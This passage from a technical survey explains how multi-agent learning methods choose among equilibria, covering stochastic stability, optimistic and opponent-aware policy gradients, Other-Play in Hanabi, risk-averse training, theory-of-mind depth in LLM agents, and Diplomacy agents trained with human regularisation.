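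The theorem assumes that, for any positive mistake rate ε and any payoffs, the selection rule has a single long-run distribution that doesn't depend on the starting point. It also assumes that the probability of each possible change shrinks in proportion to a fixed power of ε as ε approaches 0. The exponent is called the resistance of that change. In log-linear learning with ε = exp(−β), abandoning a joint stag hunt has resistance 1 and abandoning a joint hare hunt has resistance 3.

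In a one-step game, the stochastic potential of a joint action is the smallest total resistance of any tree of paths leading to it from every other joint action. The stable joint actions are those with the lowest stochastic potential. In Stag Hunt, joint hare has a potential of 1 and joint stag has 3, so joint hare is stable. Zhang and colleagues proved that the same criterion holds at every state of a Markov game. As ε goes to zero, the long-run policy uses only joint actions with the lowest stochastic potential in that state's stage game, where future values come from the same limiting policy.

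The proof is difficult because the critic's values keep changing while the actor learns. At the last step, the payoffs are the rewards, so the classical theory applies and the averaged state values converge. The payoffs one step earlier therefore converge too. Zhang and colleagues showed that a selection rule with converging payoffs behaves the same in the long run as one that used the limiting payoffs from the start, and they repeated the argument back to the first step.

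Changing the actor's rule changes which policies the framework selects:

- **Log-linear learning** selects policies that maximise the potential in a Markov potential game.
- **A rule by Marden and colleagues** selects policies with the highest total payoff, even if they are not an equilibrium.
- **A related rule** selects the deterministic Markov perfect equilibrium with the highest total payoff, if any deterministic one exists.

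In the rule by Marden and colleagues, each agent has a hidden label, "content" or "discontent". A content agent nearly always repeats its last action, and a discontent agent chooses at random. If the joint action changes or the agent was already discontent, the agent becomes content with probability ε^(1 − r), where r is its payoff on a scale from 0 to 1. With ε = 0.01, an agent always becomes content after a payoff of 1, but only one time in ten after a payoff of 0.5. Two agents who each get 0.5 both become content only one time in a hundred, so agents settle most easily on joint actions with high total payoffs.

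The second and third rules require interdependence at every state and step, meaning that any group of agents can always affect the payoff of at least one agent outside it. The Stag Hunt above fails this condition because a hare hunter gets 3 whatever its partner does.

Zhang and colleagues tested the framework on a two-step Stag Hunt. The hunters get 3.75 each if both hunt stag twice, and 1 each if both hunt hare. In 100 runs of 10,000 updates, the hunters mostly hunted hare under log-linear learning and stag under Marden and colleagues' rule.

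All these guarantees are asymptotic, and the theorem gives no convergence rate. Agents must also see one another's actions and store a value for every joint action; V-learning avoids both requirements. A version that learns from samples instead of using known transition probabilities converges to the same limits, provided that play can reach every state at every step.

### Assuming that the partner will cooperate

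Pareto Actor-Critic, the method of Christianos and colleagues, changes what an agent expects of its partners. It applies to no-conflict games, in which the same joint policies are best for every agent. Team games and Stag Hunt both qualify. When an agent evaluates one of its actions, it assumes that the others will respond in the way that is best for it:

value of aᵢ = max over a₋ᵢ of Q(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

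In Stag Hunt, stag is then worth 4 and hare 3, so policy gradient moves the agents towards stag from any starting policy. The critic needs the joint action during training, but each agent can act alone afterwards.

Friend-Q makes the same assumption as Pareto Actor-Critic, and Christianos and colleagues compared the two. Both methods solved the climbing game. The penalty game with k = −100 has two optimal joint actions, and Friend-Q agents sometimes aimed for different ones and received the penalty. Pareto Actor-Critic reached an optimal joint action, although the assumption alone doesn't determine which one the agents should choose.

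The assumption also helped in grid tasks that punish failed attempts at cooperation. In a foraging task, two agents had to collect an item together for a reward of 1, and they received a penalty of 0.6 for a failed attempt. Of nine algorithms, only Pareto Actor-Critic and a variant of it had returns well above zero. Full optimism about later steps made the critic overestimate values, so Christianos and colleagues mixed in several steps of real rewards. Using two to ten steps removed most of the overestimation in this task.

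The maximum is taken over all the partners' joint actions, whose number grows exponentially with the number of agents. A variant that replaces the critic with a coordination graph can handle teams of seven and nine StarCraft units. However, the graph represents payoffs only between pairs of agents, so the variant settled on an inferior equilibrium in a three-agent climbing game.

Optimism helps only if the partner is also optimistic. An agent trained to be optimistic keeps hunting stag even with a partner who always hunts hare, and gets 0 instead of the 3 it would get by hunting hare. In Battle of the Sexes, where the players prefer different outcomes, each player would go to its own favourite place, as with Friend-Q.

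### Anticipating the partner's learning

An agent can also account for how its current behaviour will affect what its partner learns. In Stag Hunt, hunter 2's next gradient step changes q by η(4p − 3), so a small increase in p raises that change by 4η times the increase. Each unit of q is worth 4p to hunter 1, so hunter 1 can add 4p × 4η = 16ηp to its ordinary gradient of 4q − 3. LOLA, a method Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses a correction of this form.

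With η = 0.1, the corrected gradient is 4q − 3 + 1.6p. Two hunters who start with the same probability of choosing stag now move towards stag if that probability is above 0.536, rather than above 0.75. With small steps, the share of starting points that lead to stag rises from 12.5 per cent to about 43 per cent.

Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, studied a more general method called Meta-MAPG, which looks several updates ahead. It adds two corrections to the policy gradient, one for the agent's influence on its own future learning and one for its influence on its partners' learning. Shcherbinin and colleagues tested the corrections separately in Stag Hunt and in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with 100 random seeds. The figures give the percentage of runs that ended in cooperation:

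| Method | Stag Hunt | Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 27 | 8 |
| With own-learning correction | 27 | 8 |
| With partner-learning correction | 42 | 32 |
| With both | 42 | 37 |

On a grid of 441 starting points in Stag Hunt, Meta-MAPG reached the stag equilibrium from 72 points where ordinary policy gradient usually failed, and lost none of the points where policy gradient usually succeeded. The partner-learning correction accounts for the whole gain. Policy gradient with steps of matching size still succeeded from only 27.2 per cent of starting points, so larger steps don't explain the improvement.

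Shcherbinin and colleagues built on an earlier guarantee that policy gradient converges if it starts close enough to a stable equilibrium. They proved that the correction enlarges the region of starting points covered by this guarantee if the correction itself pulls policies together near the equilibrium. They did not measure this property directly, but found that the first correction usually pointed towards joint stag hunting. A larger guaranteed region is also only indirect evidence about the full set of starting points that lead to the equilibrium.

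If the correction stays on, learning can settle at a point that is not an equilibrium of the original game. Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore recommend removing the correction once the agents are close enough to the target, after which the ordinary convergence guarantee applies. In Stag Hunt, removing it made no measurable difference, with 42.5 per cent of runs succeeding when it was removed and 41.25 per cent when it was kept.

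The evidence that the partner-learning correction helps agents with neural networks is weak. In an Overcooked kitchen that requires cooperation, agents with the correction averaged a return of 4.77, compared with 3.10 for independent PPO, but nearly all of the 4.77 came from one of the 25 runs, which had a return of 117. The median return was zero for every method. When the experimenters switched the correction off at a fixed time, none of the 25 runs learned the task.

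### Partners from separate training runs

Agents that train together can settle on any convention that works for them, and agents from another run may settle on a different one. Cross-play measures the effect of this mismatch by pairing agents from separate training runs without letting them adapt to each other first.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the problem of choosing among equilibria with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, they receive a reward of 1 for any of the first nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. In self-play, agents train only with their own partners or copies, and they settle on one of the nine levers and receive 1. Agents from two separate runs match with probability 1/9, so they receive about 0.11 on average. If every agent chose the tenth lever, they would receive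 0.9.

Other-Play leads agents to this choice by training them with randomly relabelled partners. A relabelling φ is a symmetry, meaning that it renames states, observations and actions without changing the rules or rewards of the game. The training objective is

maximise the average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂)),

where J is the shared return. A policy that pulls one of the nine equal levers now meets a partner whose lever is effectively drawn at random from the nine. No relabelling moves the tenth lever, because its payoff is different.

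Hu and colleagues justify Other-Play by arguing that if the labels carry no meaning, designers who work separately can't agree on which of several symmetric policies to use, so each in effect picks one at random. The Other-Play objective equals the return that two such designers would get, so maximising it gives the best result they can achieve. In the penalty game, swapping a and c is a symmetry, so choosing either brings (10 + k)/2 on average, while b brings 2. Other-Play therefore selects b when k is below −6, even though agents trained by self-play could earn 10.

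Hu and colleagues tested Other-Play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and give hints about colour and rank. The colours are interchangeable, so Other-Play shuffled them separately for each player. The researchers trained 12 agents for each method, varying the network design and random seed. The base algorithm was SAD, then the leading reinforcement learning method for the game. Some versions also learned to predict which of their own cards were playable.

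| Training method | Score with own partner | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

In these 2020 results, one SAD agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while its partner from another training run read the same hint as "play your second card", a failure that ordinary scores had not shown. Other-Play removes conventions that depend on a particular colour, but other conventions can remain. One agent trained with Other-Play used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that shuffling the colours doesn't affect.

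Other-Play agents also did better than self-play agents when paired with people. In Hanabi, twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. Hanabi players take turns, so this kind of coordination failure can happen even when agents don't act simultaneously.

Other-Play can still leave ties. Suppose an eleventh lever pays 1 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise. Its average payoff is the same as the tenth's, but no symmetry exchanges the two, so separate runs could choose either. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) proved in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that such ties keep Other-Play from being optimal, and that adding a tie-breaking rule makes it optimal. They did not consider this satisfactory, because the purpose of the problem was to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking.

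### Risk aversion towards a new partner

Other-Play needs to know the game's symmetries in advance. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, instead train agents to prepare for partners who behave worse than expected. Their method uses the same kind of risk-averse equilibrium with smoothed responses that Gonzales and colleagues tested in Overcooked. The agents share a reward, but each receives a private penalty for its own effort.

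This private cost can lead to free-riding, where one agent leaves most of the work to another. If two agents that learned to free-ride in separate runs are paired, neither does the work. A risk-averse agent has a reason to contribute because it considers that its partner might stop working. For symmetric two-player games, Qu and colleagues proved that if the degree of risk aversion τ exceeds C/δ², the players' expected costs differ by at most δ in equilibrium, where C depends on the game and the amount of smoothing. Under this bound, halving δ requires four times as much risk aversion.

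Risk aversion can even raise payoffs. In one of their examples, two robots push an object towards a target at distance 1. Each robot loses half the squared distance by which they miss, plus half the square of its own force. In equilibrium each pushes with an average force of 1/(3 − τε), where ε is here the amount of smoothing. Leaving aside a constant loss from random variation, the results are:

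| τε | Average force per robot | Loss per robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.111 |
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.125 |

Without risk aversion, each robot pushes too little because part of the benefit goes to the other robot. Moderate risk aversion corrects this exactly, and stronger risk aversion makes both robots push too hard.

In Stag Hunt, as discussed earlier, risk aversion makes the better equilibrium harder to reach. When the reward for hunting hare is 3 and τ = 1, a hunter prefers stag only if its partner joins with probability above 0.968, compared with 0.75 without risk aversion. Whether risk aversion helps therefore depends on whether the cautious action is to contribute or to withdraw.

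Qu and colleagues built the idea into a training algorithm called SRPO. Across their cooperative benchmarks, SRPO coordinated more reliably with unfamiliar partners than independent PPO did, and it avoided the free-riding that independent PPO often learned. They also report small preliminary experiments with teams of language models.

### Language-model agents that reason about each other

Language-model agents can often work with a new partner without joint training, but they still have to predict what that partner will do. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) varied how deeply such agents reason about each other. An agent of depth 0 does not predict its partner's action. An agent of depth 1 predicts its partner's action by assuming the partner has depth 0, then responds to that prediction. An agent of depth 2 does the same but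 assumes its partner has depth 1.

Suppose two agents earn points only if they choose different options, A or B, and an agent of depth 0 would choose A. An agent of depth 1 then chooses B, and an agent of depth 2 chooses A again. Two agents coordinate if their depths differ by one, but choose the same option if their depths are equal or differ by two, so more reasoning can make coordination worse.

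The experiments followed this pattern. The table gives the range of average results across pairs of agents, with failed attempts counted at the maximum number of steps:

| Task | Depths differ by one | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing different options, seeing the last round (points out of 75) | 75 | 0 |
| Choosing different options, seeing past totals (points out of 75) | 75 | 0 to 22 |
| Passing on a grid (steps, at most 30) | 5.9 to 6.1 | 23.4 to 30 |
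| Passing on a narrower grid (steps, at most 30) | 7.1 to 8.1 | 29.9 to 30 |
| Overcooked (steps, at most 100) | 43.8 to 51.0 | 83.5 to 100 |

Mu and colleagues also built an agent that estimates its partner's depth during play. It predicts the partner's next action under each of the three depths, records which predictions were wrong, and responds to the prediction from the most accurate depth. Another version picks a depth at random using multiplicative weights. Mu and colleagues found that the adaptive agent coordinated robustly with different kinds of partner.

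### Diplomacy

The same selection problem arises in Diplomacy, a much larger game. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and submit orders for their units simultaneously. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions in a turn. The players' scores add up to a constant, but any two players can help each other at the expense of the rest. In the no-press version, players cannot talk, so they have to coordinate through their moves.

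Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent, DORA, entirely by self-play. Its learning method resembles Nash-Q, with neural networks in place of tables. In each position, one network proposes a short list of actions for each player, and another estimates the value of the positions they lead to. The program approximates an equilibrium of the resulting stage game by regret matching, which chooses actions in proportion to their positive regret. It then trains both networks on the result. To find actions missing from the list, it changes the orders of a few neighbouring units and adds the altered action that does best against the current equilibrium.

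DORA reached superhuman play in a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. Equilibrium selection is not a problem there, because in a two-player zero-sum game every equilibrium has the same value, and strategies from different equilibria also form an equilibrium when paired. Neither property holds in the seven-player game.

In the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues found that one agent trained on human games did extremely poorly among six copies of DORA, and that one copy of DORA also underperformed among six human-trained agents. If one type of agent had been weaker, it should have done badly in both tests while the other did well. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that self-play had probably reached an equilibrium incompatible with human conventions.

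*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) addressed this by starting from networks trained to imitate human players and penalising departures from the imitation policy. With imitation policy τ, estimated action values q and penalty strength λ, the regularised choice is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(q(a)/λ).

Penalizing agents for departing from human play can determine which equilibrium they reach. Suppose two players each choose convention A or B and get a reward of 1 if they match. Ordinary self-play may settle on either convention. If humans choose A 90 per cent of the time and the penalty's weight, λ, is 1, the only stable policy chooses A with probability 0.957. If λ is 0.1, a second stable policy almost always chooses B. The penalty has to be strong enough to rule out the convention humans rarely use, but a stronger penalty also preserves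 more human mistakes.

The Diplomacy method, DiL-piKL, uses a range of λ values to represent players who follow human habits more or less closely. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, two agents trained with it ranked first and third by Elo rating.
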